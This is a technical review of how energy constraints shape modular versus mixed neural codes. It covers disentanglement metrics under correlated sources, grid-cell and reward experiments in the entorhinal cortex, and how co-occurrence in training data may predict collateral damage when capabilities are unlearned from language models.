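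The theory may apply better to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study transformers, than to transformers themselves. Sparse autoencoders usually have nonnegative units, a penalty on activity and a linear read-out, and Dorrell and colleagues include a network of this kind among their convex problems. Features that often appear together could therefore share units in the autoencoder even if the transformer represents them separately, so mixed features in a sparse autoencoder are weak evidence about how the transformer is organised.

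## Measuring single-unit modularity when sources are correlated

To test the range criterion, researchers have to compare units across datasets whose sources depend on each other to different degrees. Many modularity scores assume independent sources, which can bias the comparison. A modular unit also carries information about any source correlated with the one it encodes, so it scores as partly mixed on these measures.

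### A pure unit with a low score

Mutual information measures how many bits of information one variable provides about another. Suppose again that the rat and the reward are at the same end of the track 90% of the time, and that a unit copies the reward's location. The unit carries 1 bit about the reward's location, the maximum. It also carries 0.53 bits about the rat's location, because knowing where the reward is cuts the uncertainty about where the rat is from 1 bit to 0.47.

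Whittington and colleagues scored their networks with the mutual information ratio (MIR). If I(n, f) is the mutual information between unit n and source f, the unit's preference for its favourite source is

rₙ = max_f I(n, f) / Σ_f I(n, f).

With F sources, the score for the whole network is

MIR = (average of rₙ − 1/F) / (1 − 1/F),

where the average covers only active units. As before, 0 means no preference and 1 means a complete preference.

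The reward unit has a preference of 1/1.53, or 0.65. A unit that copies the rat's position has the same preference, so this perfectly modular code has an MIR of 0.31, compared with 1 if the sources were independent. A plot of MIR against correlation would therefore slope downwards even if the network never changed.

If two sources have the same entropy (uncertainty in bits), a perfectly modular code scores (1 − ν)/(1 + ν) instead of 1, where ν is the fraction of one source's entropy removed by knowing the other. For a given ν, this error is the same whether the corners of the sources' joint range are filled or empty.

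### Gaps, ratios and predictors

For each source, the mutual information gap (MIG) takes the difference in information between the two most informative units and divides it by the source's entropy, then averages the results across sources. It therefore measures whether each source is encoded in only one unit, which differs from modularity, where each unit encodes only one source. *Measuring Disentanglement*, a 2020 review of metrics, shows that copying one source into two units gives a MIG of 0, even though both units encode only that source. This makes MIG a poor test of the energy theory, which allows any number of units for each source.

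Hsu and colleagues introduced InfoM, which uses the same formula as MIR but first divides each mutual information by the source's entropy, so that sources with many values do not dominate. For continuous units, they estimate information from the distances between neighbouring data points, because sorting activities into bins gave results that depended heavily on the choice of bins.

DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) trains a model to predict each source from all the units and records how important each unit is to each prediction. A unit's disentanglement is 1 − H(P)/log F, where P lists the share of the unit's importance that goes to each source, H(P) is the entropy of those shares, and F is the number of sources. The overall score is the average across units, weighted by their total importance. Correlation between sources does not necessarily lower the score, because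 a model with access to every unit can predict the rat's position without using the reward unit.

Values from different scores are not interchangeable. On Falcor3D, one of the image datasets that Hsu and colleagues used, the β-VAE and latent quantization both had an InfoM of 0.71, but their DCI disentanglement scores were 0.32 and 0.50.

### Conditioning on the other sources

Dorrell and colleagues designed conditional InfoM (CInfoM) to remove the effect of correlation. It measures how much a unit reveals about a source when all the other sources are already known. The calculation for a unit z and source sᵢ has four steps:

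1. Estimate the information that z carries about all the sources together, I(z; s).
2. Estimate it again without source i, and subtract. The difference is the conditional information, I(z; sᵢ | s₋ᵢ), where s₋ᵢ stands for all the other sources.
3. Divide by H(sᵢ | s₋ᵢ), the uncertainty about source i that remains when the others are known.
4. Repeat for every unit and source, then apply the InfoM formula to the results.

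The reward unit carries 1 bit of information about both sources together and 0.53 bits about the rat's position alone. The difference, 0.47 bits, equals the uncertainty about the reward's location that remains once the rat's position is known, so the unit's value for the reward is 1. Its value for the rat's position is 0 because the position adds no information about the unit once the reward's location is known.

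The table compares this modular code with a mixed code whose units are p + r and p − r, where p and r are the positions of the rat and the reward, each coded as −1 or 1. The comparison assumes unlimited data and a linear predictor for DCI.

| Score | Modular, independent sources | Modular, same end 90% | Mixed, independent sources | Mixed, same end 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.80 |
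| MIR or InfoM | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CInfoM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With correlated sources, MIG ranks the mixed code above the modular one. The unit p + r carries 0.9 bits of information about each source and p − r carries only 0.1, so each source appears to have its own unit, even though both share p + r.

CInfoM also detects nonlinear mixing that MIR and InfoM can miss. Suppose the sources are independent and a unit is active only when the rat and the reward are at opposite ends. The unit's activity carries no information about either source alone, so its MIR is undefined (zero divided by zero). But once one source is known, the unit's activity determines the other, so CInfoM correctly rates the unit as mixed.

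When a linear read-out must recover the sources, Dorrell and colleagues count only information that a linear model can extract. The subtraction in step 2 then works only if the model predicts the sources jointly. If it predicts each source separately, the terms for the other sources cancel and the result is no longer conditional on them.

CInfoM needs discrete sources, labels for all of them and enough examples of the rare combinations. If the rat and the reward are at the same end 99% of the time, they are at opposite ends in only about ten of 1,000 examples. For the reward unit, step 2 subtracts 0.92 bits from 1 bit, which leaves 0.08 bits, so an error of 0.02 bits in either estimate changes the result by a quarter. If the neurons are noisy, each combination needs repeated trials, because random variation in a single trial can look like information about the sources.

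Slight mixing can also look severe. Without noise, a unit with activity r + 0.01p has a different activity for each of the four combinations. Its activity therefore determines both sources completely, so it scores 0, the same as a unit that weights them equally.

### Measuring how dependent the sources are

To compare datasets, Dorrell and colleagues plotted modularity against normalised source multi-information (NSI):

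NSI = (Σᵢ H(sᵢ) − H(s)) / (Σᵢ H(sᵢ) − maxᵢ H(sᵢ)).

The numerator is the multi-information, the number of bits saved by describing the sources together instead of separately. The denominator is the largest value the multi-information could have, given the entropy of each source. NSI is 0 if the sources are independent and 1 if one source determines all the others.

In the 90% example, the separate entropies add up to 2 bits and the joint entropy is 1.47 bits, so NSI is 0.53. In the earlier example with four equally common situations, where the rat and the reward are never both at an end, NSI is 0.67 even though the correlation is zero.

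NSI does not depend on where the missing combinations are. Removing either the centre or one corner of the three-by-three grid gives an NSI of 0.08, but the energy theorem predicts modular units in the first case and mixed units in the second. In the corner-cutting experiments described earlier, datasets with the same NSI produced units that were mixed to different degrees, so the amount of dependence alone does not determine how mixed the units are. Dorrell and colleagues used conditional scores in those experiments to keep correlation from creating a false difference.

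### Other ways to score correlated codes

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested scores on hand-constructed codes, so any change came from the score itself, not from training. For a perfectly modular code with five or more sources, MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation between the sources rose from 0 to 0.99.

Other scores instead overstate modularity when sources are correlated. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each source with one unit and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can approach 1 for a mixed code when the sources are highly correlated. If each of two units encodes its own source plus half of the other, their formula gives a correlation between unit and source of 0.89 for independent sources and 0.99 for sources with a correlation of 0.9. MCC was the most common score in their review, appearing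 in 25 of 62 papers on recovering sources.

DCI can overstate modularity when there are many more units than sources, as in most tests of the energy theory. Joshi and colleagues found that the DCI of a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many units as sources to about 0.80 with ten times as many.

T-MEX, a score from *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025), is closely related to CInfoM. It tests whether each unit still depends on each source given all the others, then compares the results with the pattern the researcher expects. Joshi and colleagues found that the score stayed near 1 for the modular code at every correlation they tried. A perfect code can still fail some tests by chance. With five units and five sources, 20 of the 25 unit-source pairs should be unrelated, so a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about one error.

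*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) proposes a score called minimality, the fraction of a unit's information that concerns its preferred source. The reward unit scores 1 however strongly the sources are correlated. The mixed code in the table scores 0.33 with independent sources and 0.42 in the 90% example, although the code is the same.

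They consider such a rise desirable, because a mixed unit carries more information about its main source when the sources are correlated. That suits someone who wants to predict a source from a unit, but CInfoM is better for finding out which sources affect the unit.

Even so, minimality did well in a test close to that question. Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 image networks on each of three datasets and measured how each unit responded when one source changed and the others stayed fixed. Minimality agreed strongly with this measure at every level of correlation, while most of the other scores agreed weakly or ranked the networks in the opposite order. They did not test CInfoM.

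Researchers still apply ordinary scores to correlated data. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that DCI fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 when pairs of sources in Shapes3D were correlated. The drop was smaller than the spread between training runs, and we cannot tell from the score alone whether the code changed.

Another option is to train on correlated data but measure the units on uncorrelated data, as Roth and colleagues did. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) also does this. In the rat example, testing all four combinations equally often would restore the modular code's MIR to 1. But if some combinations were missing from training, the result partly reflects how the network extrapolates to them.

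### When one source determines another

If the rat and the reward are always at the same end, knowing one leaves no uncertainty about the other. Step 3 of CInfoM then divides zero by zero, so the score is undefined for every code. MIR and minimality are defined, but they cannot distinguish modular units from mixed ones because MIR is 0 and minimality is 1 for every active unit. One source never changes without the other in the data, so researchers have to change one source alone or treat the two as a single source. Ablation tests do not solve this problem, because they show which function a unit supports, not which source drives it.

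One source can also determine the other but not vice versa. For example, a rat's speed determines whether it is moving. A unit that tracks only whether the rat is moving has no conditional information about either source, so CInfoM cannot score it.

CInfoM can be undefined even when every pair of sources is independent. In the earlier example with three sources, the third is 1 exactly when the first two are equal, so any two sources determine the third and CInfoM is undefined. MIR still correctly gives 1 to modular units and 0 to a unit that adds all three sources.

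This is a practical risk for researchers who try to condition on everything they can measure. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measured quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current times resistance gives voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. Each quantity follows from the other three, so a unit that tracks voltage carries no information about any one of them given the other three.

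### When an analyst leaves out a source

Leaving a source out causes a different error, which Dorrell and colleagues demonstrated with a simulated animal that keeps track of three objects. They trained a linear recurrent network with energy penalties and nonnegative activity. The animal moved around a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges were joined. At the start of each trial, the network received the objects' positions relative to the animal. After that, it received only the animal's movements and had to keep reporting where each object was.

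In 80% of rooms, the objects were in random positions and could share a square. In the rest, they formed a diagonal line, each one step north-east of the next. Their positions were therefore correlated, but every combination was possible. As the theory predicts, each unit was conditionally informative about only one object.

Dorrell and colleagues then repeated the analysis as if they did not know about the third object. Although the network was the same, the units for that object now seemed to respond to both of the others, because the analysis could no longer condition on the source that actually drove them.

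Given how often the objects formed a line, a unit that fully encoded the third object's position would carry about 0.26 bits of false information about the first object when the second is known, and the same amount about the second when the first is known. This is only about 9% of the maximum, but CInfoM compares the two values only with each other, so the unit scores 0, the same as a unit that fully encodes both objects. Reporting the amount of information as well as the ratio would help reveal such cases, although noisy mixed units can also carry little information.

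The same error could affect brain recordings. Hardcastle and colleagues reported neurons in the entorhinal cortex that responded to mixtures of variables such as position, heading and speed. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons may encode a single unmeasured variable correlated with the measured ones. They still think many of the neurons are truly mixed, and point to clear evidence that some combine position and velocity to update the brain's estimate of location. Their simulation shows that false mixing can occur but does not estimate how common it is.

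Experimenters can prevent this error by varying the measured sources independently of each other and of anything else the neuron might encode. This is easier for cues they control than for an animal's own behaviour. Unmeasured variables can also hide real mixing. If a neuron responds to position and to an unmeasured variable that is independent of everything measured, it will seem to encode position alone.

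## Grid cells and entorhinal cell types as a test

The fullest comparison between the energy account and brain recordings concerns the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that helps animals keep track of where they are. A good theory should explain why many entorhinal neurons encode a single spatial variable, and why the same kinds of neuron have also responded to rewards in some experiments.

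### The cells and their groups

A grid cell fires at many places in an enclosure, and these firing fields form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. An object-vector cell fires when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object, such as just north of it, wherever the object is. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction. Animals can face almost any direction at almost any place, so the range rule favours separate cells for heading and position.

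Grid cells form groups called grid modules, and a rat has only a few. Cells in the same module fire on the same lattice of positions, shifted by a different amount in each cell, and the lattice differs between modules. Despite the name, a grid module is a group of cells, not a modular unit. All grid modules encode position, which leaves open why the brain divides one variable among several groups of cells.

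### Objects that move and objects that stay

Whittington and colleagues modelled an animal that has to know where it is and how to reach the nearest object. The animal's world is a 16-by-16 grid of locations with up to eight objects. At each location, linear read-outs of the units' activities must predict the location, whether an object is there, and which moves lead towards the nearest object. The model must also imitate path integration, which means updating one's location from one's own movements. For each possible move, a weight matrix must turn the activity at one location into the activity at the next.

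During training, the model first adjusts its activities to fit a new arrangement of objects, then adjusts the weights that all arrangements share. The loss penalises activity and weights, as in the earlier simulations.

When the objects moved between worlds and the units had ReLUs, two kinds of unit appeared. One kind kept the same grid-like map wherever the objects were. The other kind responded at fixed displacements from the objects and was often silent when there were no objects. Without the ReLU, only one kind appeared, and its maps were irregular with many peaks. This fits the argument that nonnegativity makes the units' axes meaningful.

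When the objects never moved, the grid-like fields shifted to align with them, and the activity around one object became similar to the activity around another. Location now determined the displacement from every object, so the two sources could no longer vary independently.

The two models differed in the variety of their training data as well as in the relationship between objects and space, which weakens the comparison. The model with fixed objects saw a single world throughout training, while the other saw many. The theorems also don't cover these models, because their ReLU codes need not be linear in the sources. Even if the theory explains why the cells separate, it doesn't explain why a grid cell's fields form hexagons.

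### Two experiments on reward

Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goals*, recorded from four rats on a round board with 177 small wells. Each day the researchers hid food in three randomly chosen wells, and the rats learned the locations over about 40 trials. The rats also explored the board without food before and after learning, so the researchers could compare the cells' maps under the same conditions.

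Of the 56 grid cells, 89% had at least one field that moved significantly towards a reward location. Fields within about 30 cm of a reward moved most, and more distant ones hardly moved. The number, size and spacing of the fields did not change significantly. Rats visited the reward locations more often after learning, but differences in their paths, speed and heading did not explain the shifts. The next morning, the fields still clustered around the previous day's rewards.

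Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo (2019), in *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, compared a task in which rats foraged freely for randomly placed food with one in which they had to remember a rewarded location. Dorrell and colleagues report that the rewards rotated the grid in this experiment but left the cells purely spatial.

Whittington and colleagues had argued that the grid warped when rewards stayed in place and the rats ran stereotyped routes between them, because space was then no longer independent of reward and behaviour. But Dorrell and colleagues point out that reward and position were not statistically independent in either experiment. Even with some free foraging, the rats in the second experiment were much more likely to find food in certain places.

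Range independence does distinguish the two experiments. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, free foraging for randomly placed food allowed every combination of position and reward, although some were rare. In the experiment by Boccara and colleagues, rewards were limited to three wells on a board each day, which ruled out most combinations. The theory therefore favours separate cells in the first experiment and mixed cells in the second.

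The same rats provide some further support. Three of the four also explored a familiar open arena with scattered crumbs, and their grids were more regular there than on the board. When Boccara and colleagues moved the fields in the open-arena maps towards imaginary goals by realistic amounts, the maps lost a similar degree of regularity. However, the arena had no wells, so it differed from the board in more than the placement of food.

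### Problems with the contrast

Butler and colleagues, who ran the second study, write that the maps "restructured to incorporate a learned reward location", and that this made it easier to decode the rat's position near the reward. A pure rotation would not obviously have such a local effect, although the improvement could have come from cells other than grid cells. Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World* describes both experiments as showing that reward training deformed the grid, and Yasinski's *Memories Can Distort the Brain's GPS* also treats them as agreeing.

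A rotated grid raises another difficulty for the theory. If a new reward rotates the map, a cell's activity at a given spot changes, so the cell is not strictly modular. To call the cell purely spatial, one has to ignore the map's orientation and count only changes in the map's internal shape.

The explanation also depends on the period over which the brain economises. Boccara and colleagues chose new wells each day, so over a long enough time a reward could have been anywhere. But they analysed 13 daily sessions from four rats, or about ten reward locations per rat, so most combinations were missing even across days. In the second experiment, however, the explanation requires pooling the two tasks, because the memory task alone had a particular rewarded location. The theory does not specify the length of this period in advance.

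The geometry of an enclosure can distort grids, just as rewards can. *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, a review, describes distortions near the borders of an enclosure and an almost complete loss of the grid in irregular shapes such as trapezoids. When researchers stretch or shrink an enclosure, the fields stretch or shrink by roughly half as much. A distorted grid therefore doesn't prove that a cell has begun to encode reward.

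### Changing the share of fixed rooms

Dorrell and colleagues tested their explanation with the same kind of recurrent network and the same small room with joined edges that they used in their simulation with three objects. This time the network received the position of a single reward at the start, and then had to keep outputting the animal's position and its displacement from the reward.

Dorrell and colleagues exposed each network to many rooms. In some, the reward could be anywhere, which allowed all 81 combinations of position and displacement. In the others, it was always in one of two places, which allowed only 18. They varied the share of rooms with only two reward locations from one network to another.

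The units stayed separate as long as some rooms had random rewards, and became mixed when every room had fixed rewards. Statistical independence cannot explain this, since the sources were already dependent when only some rooms had fixed rewards. This is also better evidence than the earlier model with fixed objects, because it includes intermediate cases.

A brain might not have such a sharp threshold. If it tolerates errors, as the network did in the earlier example with one rare corner, mixing should appear while a few rewards are still random.

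The joined edges matter too. In a real enclosure, an animal at the west wall never has a reward to its west, so some combinations of position and displacement are missing even if the reward can be anywhere. On the straight track used earlier, let the rat's position p and the reward's location r be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The displacement r − p then ranges from −2 to 2. A unit for position uses an energy of 1.33, and one for displacement uses 4.67, but a unit for their sum, which is r, uses only 1.33. By the linear theorem, the best code for position and displacement is therefore mixed.

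So the range rule alone does not explain why separate cells encode position and displacement in a walled box. This is less of a problem if the brain tracks displacement only from nearby objects, because the walls then rule out combinations only near the edges. But that is an additional assumption, and the problem did not arise in the simulation because it had no walls.

The reward experiments also did not measure the overlap between the patterns that position and reward produce in the cells' inputs. Dorrell and colleagues showed that this overlap can change which code is best.

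### Why some frequencies should share units

The theory's explanation of grid modules starts with waves in time. A linear recurrent network that receives no further input can produce only oscillations that grow, fade or stay steady, plus a constant. Growing oscillations use ever more energy and fading ones soon stop helping, so only steady ones remain useful. If the network has to output two waves of different frequencies, will it give each wave its own units?

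Measure time so that the slower wave is cos t, and let a mixed unit add a little of the faster one:

g(t) = cos t + δ cos(ωt + φ) + b.

Here ω is the ratio of the two frequencies, δ is the size of the faster wave, φ is its timing, and b is the bias. The waves are uncorrelated over a long run, so the earlier inequality becomes b² > 1 + δ². If this inequality holds for every δ and φ, separate units are best.

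If ω is a whole number, the faster wave is at the same point in its cycle every time the slower one reaches its minimum. The faster wave can therefore peak at each of these points, which raises every minimum of the sum and reduces the bias. With ω = 2 and δ = 0.2, for example, the lowest value of the sum is −0.8, and the mixed unit uses 1.16 units of energy, about a quarter less than the 1.56 used by two separate units.

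With a ratio of 3/2, this no longer works. The faster wave has opposite values at successive minima of the slower wave, so any timing that raises one trough lowers the next. With an irrational ratio, the two waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, including both minima together. The bias then has to be 1 + |δ|, and separate units use less energy.

Dorrell and colleagues conclude that two frequencies should share units only if one is a whole-number multiple of the other. Their printed argument for these multiples uses the wrong sign for even ones and a sine wave that doesn't help for odd ones. The conclusion still holds, because a cosine timed to peak at each trough works for both. For other ratios, they prove the result only for waves that start in phase, and otherwise rely on simulations. They also assume a penalty on recurrent weights strong enough to keep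 extra frequencies out of the network.

The length of the task also matters. Over a short run, a ratio very close to 2 is practically the same as 2, so the units should mix. A longer run would include the combinations missing from the short one, which would favour separation.

To check these predictions, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 16 units and measured which frequencies each unit carried. Linear networks were trained to produce two cosine waves from regular input pulses. Units mixed the waves when one frequency was twice the other, and separated them when the ratio was irrational or another fraction.

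ReLU networks showed the same pattern on a harder task, outputting waves at the sum and the difference of two input frequencies. The pattern depended on the ratio of the output frequencies, not the input frequencies. This is useful evidence because the task requires a nonlinear computation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

All the networks in the whole-number condition used a ratio of 2, where the saving is large. The saving shrinks quickly for higher multiples and is less than 2% when one frequency is ten times the other. Training might not find a saving that small.

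### From frequencies to grid modules

A grid cell's map can be built from waves across the floor rather than waves in time. In an earlier model by the same group, the most efficient code for position contained several lattices whose frequencies were not whole-number multiples of each other, and different cells carried different lattices. The frequency result explains why the lattices were in separate cells. It may also explain why a single cell can have sharp firing fields, since a sharp repeating pattern contains multiples of its basic frequency, and those frequencies should share a cell.

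Grid modules are a fairly weak test, however. Almost any ratio between two lattices favours separate cells, so finding separate modules rules out very little. The frequency result alone also doesn't predict how many modules a rat should have or how their spacings should compare.

Dorrell and colleagues cite other theories, by Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) and by Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), who assumed that there are multiple modules and showed that they form a good code for space. For example, a pattern that repeats every three steps and another that repeats every four can together identify 12 positions, although neither can alone. Such theories can also give the best ratio between the lattice spacings, which the frequency result cannot.

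A third approach, which includes Burak and Fiete's 2009 model, describes circuits that could perform path integration within a module. Dorrell and colleagues object that neither these circuits nor the coding theories show why several modules are better than every other way of encoding space. But the accounts may be compatible. Coding accuracy could explain why the brain needs several lattices, energy use could explain why each has its own cells, and circuit models could explain how those cells work.

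*A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, a modelling study, lists as an open question whether a fixed scaling factor sets the grid spacings or whether they adjust to the environment. If they adjust, researchers could look for cases where one spacing becomes a whole-number multiple of another and check whether cells begin to mix the two.

### Cells that mix although nothing is missing

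Entorhinal cells that combine position and velocity are a more direct problem for the range rule. An animal can move in most directions from most places, so the rule on its own would favour separate cells for the two variables. Dorrell and colleagues cite recordings of the combined cells by Vollan and colleagues (2025). Unmeasured variables do not explain these cells, even if they explain part of the mixing that Hardcastle and colleagues reported in 2017.

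The computation account explains these cells easily. To update its location, the brain has to shift its map by an amount that depends on the animal's movement, and that requires units that combine location and movement. The models by Dorrell, Whittington and their colleagues don't need such units because they use a different weight matrix for each movement. A brain can't change all its connections at every step, so these models leave out a computation that would force some real cells to be mixed-selective.

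Reward can also affect cells when no combination is missing. *Parahippocampal neurons encode task-relevant information for goal-directed navigation* compared journeys back from a goal with and without a reward. Both kinds of journey covered every segment of the maze, so the range rule would favour separate units for segment and reward. But between 60% and 73% of the 565 units, depending on the segment, fired more after the animal had received no reward. Differences in behaviour or arousal could partly explain this, but the units would still be responding to more than position.

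Other recordings fit the energy account better. Issa, Radvansky and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward*, found separate groups of neurons for approaching a goal, leaving it and consuming the reward. When the researchers moved the reward, the firing of all three groups shifted with it immediately. These events never happen together, so they resemble categories. Whittington and colleagues proved that representing categories with separate units uses the least energy.

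### An experiment that would decide

The energy theory came after both reward experiments, so it explained results that were already known. A new experiment could test it by keeping the most rewarded places the same and changing only whether rewards ever appear elsewhere.

Researchers could train three groups of animals on a circular track, which has no walls to rule out combinations:

- For the first group, the reward is always at one of two places.
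- For the second, it is at one of those places on 90% of trials and anywhere on the track on the rest.
- For the third, it is equally likely to be anywhere.

A cue at the start of each trial would tell the animal where the reward is, as the initial input does in the simulation. The researchers would test all three groups on the same trials, covering every combination of position and reward location, and compare the same cells on laps with similar running speeds. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* used a similar method in the hippocampus. After the reward moved within an unchanged environment, about 21% of place cells kept firing at the same location on the track, and about 5% shifted their firing to follow the reward.

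If range matters most, the second group should have separate cells, like the third, even though its rewards are nearly as predictable as the first group's. If grid fields move towards places where rewards are common, the second group should look much more like the first. Lowering the share of random trials from 10% to 5% and then 1% would also show how rare a combination can become before the brain stops treating it as possible. If mixing increased steadily from fully random rewards to fully fixed ones, that would count against the range rule.

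## Predicting the cost of removing a capability from its co-occurrence with others

The training data could help predict how much other knowledge a model will lose when an engineer removes a capability, if two claims are true. The first is that capabilities that occur together in the data come to share representations or parameters, which researchers call entanglement. The second is that removing a capability does more damage to the knowledge meant to be kept when the two are entangled. Different experiments address each claim, and none appears to have tested both in the same models.

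### A narrow skill inside a broad one

The range test can apply to capabilities if each one is treated as a source whose value is 1 in documents that use it and 0 in the rest. Suppose general chemistry appears in 10% of documents and a narrow laboratory skill in 2%, always together with general chemistry. Then 90% of documents use neither, 8% use only general chemistry, 2% use both, and none use the laboratory skill alone, so that corner of the range is empty.

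Now test a unit that encodes the broad skill minus the narrow one, so w = (1, −1). This difference is never below 0 and averages 0.08, so its lowest value relative to the mean is −0.08. The covariance of the two skills is 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.018. The two sides of the inequality are

left: (−0.08)² − 2 × 0.018 = −0.0296,

right: 0.1² + 0.02² = 0.0104.

The left side is smaller, so the best code contains mixed units. The two sides differ by 0.04, which is the energy that the mixed unit saves. The mixed unit is active only when the broad skill appears alone, which uses 0.08, while two separate units use 0.12. For any nested pair of skills that each appear in less than half of all documents, the difference is twice the frequency of the narrow skill, so the theorem always predicts mixing.

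This result also holds for nonlinear units. With only three combinations, any pattern of activity is a weighted sum of the two sources plus a constant, so the linear theorem covers every code.

If only activity and read-out weights are penalized, however, the best mixed code's total penalty is just 2.3% or so lower than the best modular code's. In one version of this mixed code, the broad skill's unit is a third less active when the narrow skill is present. A second unit, active only then, supplies both the missing third and the narrow skill.

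Switching off that second unit would remove the narrow skill. It would leave the broad skill intact in documents that use it alone, but weaken it by a third in documents that use both. The theory therefore predicts a modest loss in retained performance, concentrated in the material closest to what was removed. Cutting only the connection from the second unit to the narrow skill's output would avoid even this loss, but the hidden layer would still carry the information.

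Real skills are rarely nested so perfectly. A single document with the narrow skill alone fills the empty corner, and the linear theorem then favours separate units. Nonlinear codes depend on frequency instead. Extending the previous section's calculation to rare features of unequal frequency gives a simple rule: mixed units save energy if

P(broad | narrow) + P(narrow | broad) > 1.

In this example, the sum is 1 + 0.2. Mixing would stop saving energy if fewer than 83% of the documents with the narrow skill also had the broad one.

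### What one number per document assumes

A transformer computes activations at each token, so two skills that always appear in the same document may rarely be active at the same time. For example, a long article may use general chemistry in one paragraph and the narrow skill much later. Counting co-occurrence within paragraphs instead of documents could change the prediction.

Yes-or-no values also hide differences of degree and labelling errors. Suppose every document that uses the narrow skill also uses the broad one. If a classifier misses the broad skill in just one of these documents, the data will appear to include the narrow skill without the broad one, and the linear theorem's prediction will be reversed.

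The prediction also depends on how the analyst divides up the skills. The same documents can be described by two other sources that never occur together, "broad skill without the narrow one" and "narrow skill". For a unit that adds these two sources, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and the weight penalty then favours separate units. The data are the same, but the network has to output different variables. Nobody gives a language model a list of variables to output, so it is unclear which description applies.

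A capability involves several variables, and two capabilities may have some in common, such as arithmetic or the same grammar, even if no document uses both capabilities. They could then share units, and counting how often they occur together would not reveal this overlap.

### Does co-occurrence lead to sharing in language models?

An experiment with languages comes closest to a direct test. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English paired with French, German or Spanish. They trained some models on ordinary web text and others on web text from which they had removed every document they identified as containing both languages, about 2% of the total.

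They then found each sentence or word's nearest neighbour among the model's representations of the other language, and measured how often that neighbour was its translation. The table gives the results for two of the 24 layers.

| Representation | With mixed documents | Without mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, layer 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% |
| Sentences, layer 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Words, layer 6 | 40.7% | 19.7% |
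| Words, layer 12 | 68.7% | 55.1% |

Co-occurrence therefore affected how closely words matched, but sentences with the same meaning stayed close together without it. Translation scores depended more on translated documents than on documents that merely mixed languages. Removing the mixed documents cut the average score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the translated documents, 14% of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Restoring the documents that merely mixed languages, 72% of those removed, raised it only to 12.4.

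If two languages never appear in the same document, they resemble exclusive categories, for which the energy account predicts separate units. The sentence results don't contradict this, because they concern directions of activity rather than single units. But they show that two bodies of knowledge can have similar representations even when they almost never appear together.

Models trained separately on different languages can develop similar representations. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied models that had each learned a single language from unrelated text. They could map the hidden states of one model onto those of another with a single rotation, fitted on translated sentences. Co-occurrence between languages cannot explain this match, because each model learned only one language, but similar content can. Similar content might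 also lead a single model to share representations between languages.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) links co-occurrence counts in training data to how models represent facts, but does not measure whether capabilities share representations. For each of 25 kinds of fact, such as countries and their capitals, the researchers tested whether a single linear map could take the model from the subject to the object, and whether editing the subject's representation changed the answer as the map predicted. Success correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often subjects and objects appeared together in training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the linear map worked reliably once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times, whether the model reached that count early or late in training. The threshold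 for the smaller OLMo model was about 4,000.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words appear together more often when they are closer in a tree of nested categories, such as organism, animal and bird. They prove that the main directions of variation in word vectors should then separate broad branches first and finer ones later. They found this pattern in simple word vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model.

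A narrow concept might consist of a broad one plus a refinement orthogonal to it, in which case deleting the refinement would leave the broad concept unharmed. However, Nava and Wyart find that this orthogonality is only approximate, and they study words, which are much simpler than skills.

There is very little evidence from single neurons. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, describes a neuron in Qwen3.8-27B that responds mainly to texts about tipping points and slightly to texts about ecology and thermodynamics, where tipping points are a common theme. We would expect this pattern if topics share neurons because they co-occur. But this is one chosen neuron, Nordfors does not disclose how it was mapped, and the explanation is only a proposal.

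### Scoring entanglement

Testing whether entanglement increases the damage to retained capabilities requires a measure of entanglement. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) use three scores that compare a model's activity on two bodies of text. They average the last layer's activity over all tokens in each of 1,024 sampled passages and scale the result to unit length, so each body of text becomes a set of points. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) instead compare the directions that carry a hazardous capability with those that carry general abilities.

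| Score | What it compares | More entangled if |
|---|---|---|
| Variance entanglement score | Spread within each cloud and distance between clouds | Higher |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Mean positions of the clouds after a nonlinear transformation | Lower |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | How far points must move to turn one cloud into the other, averaged over random directions | Lower |
| Subspace overlap | Angles between two sets of directions | Higher |

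The subspace overlap is the average of cos²θ over the angles θ between the two sets of directions. It is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if the capability's directions all lie within the subspace for general abilities. In the earlier example, where two directions are 53 degrees apart, it is 0.36.

Rotating the activity leaves all four scores essentially unchanged, so they do not show whether two capabilities have their own units. The energy theorems, however, make predictions about units. Even if they correctly predict mixed units, the entanglement score could be low, because two capabilities can occupy separate subspaces when every unit serves both.

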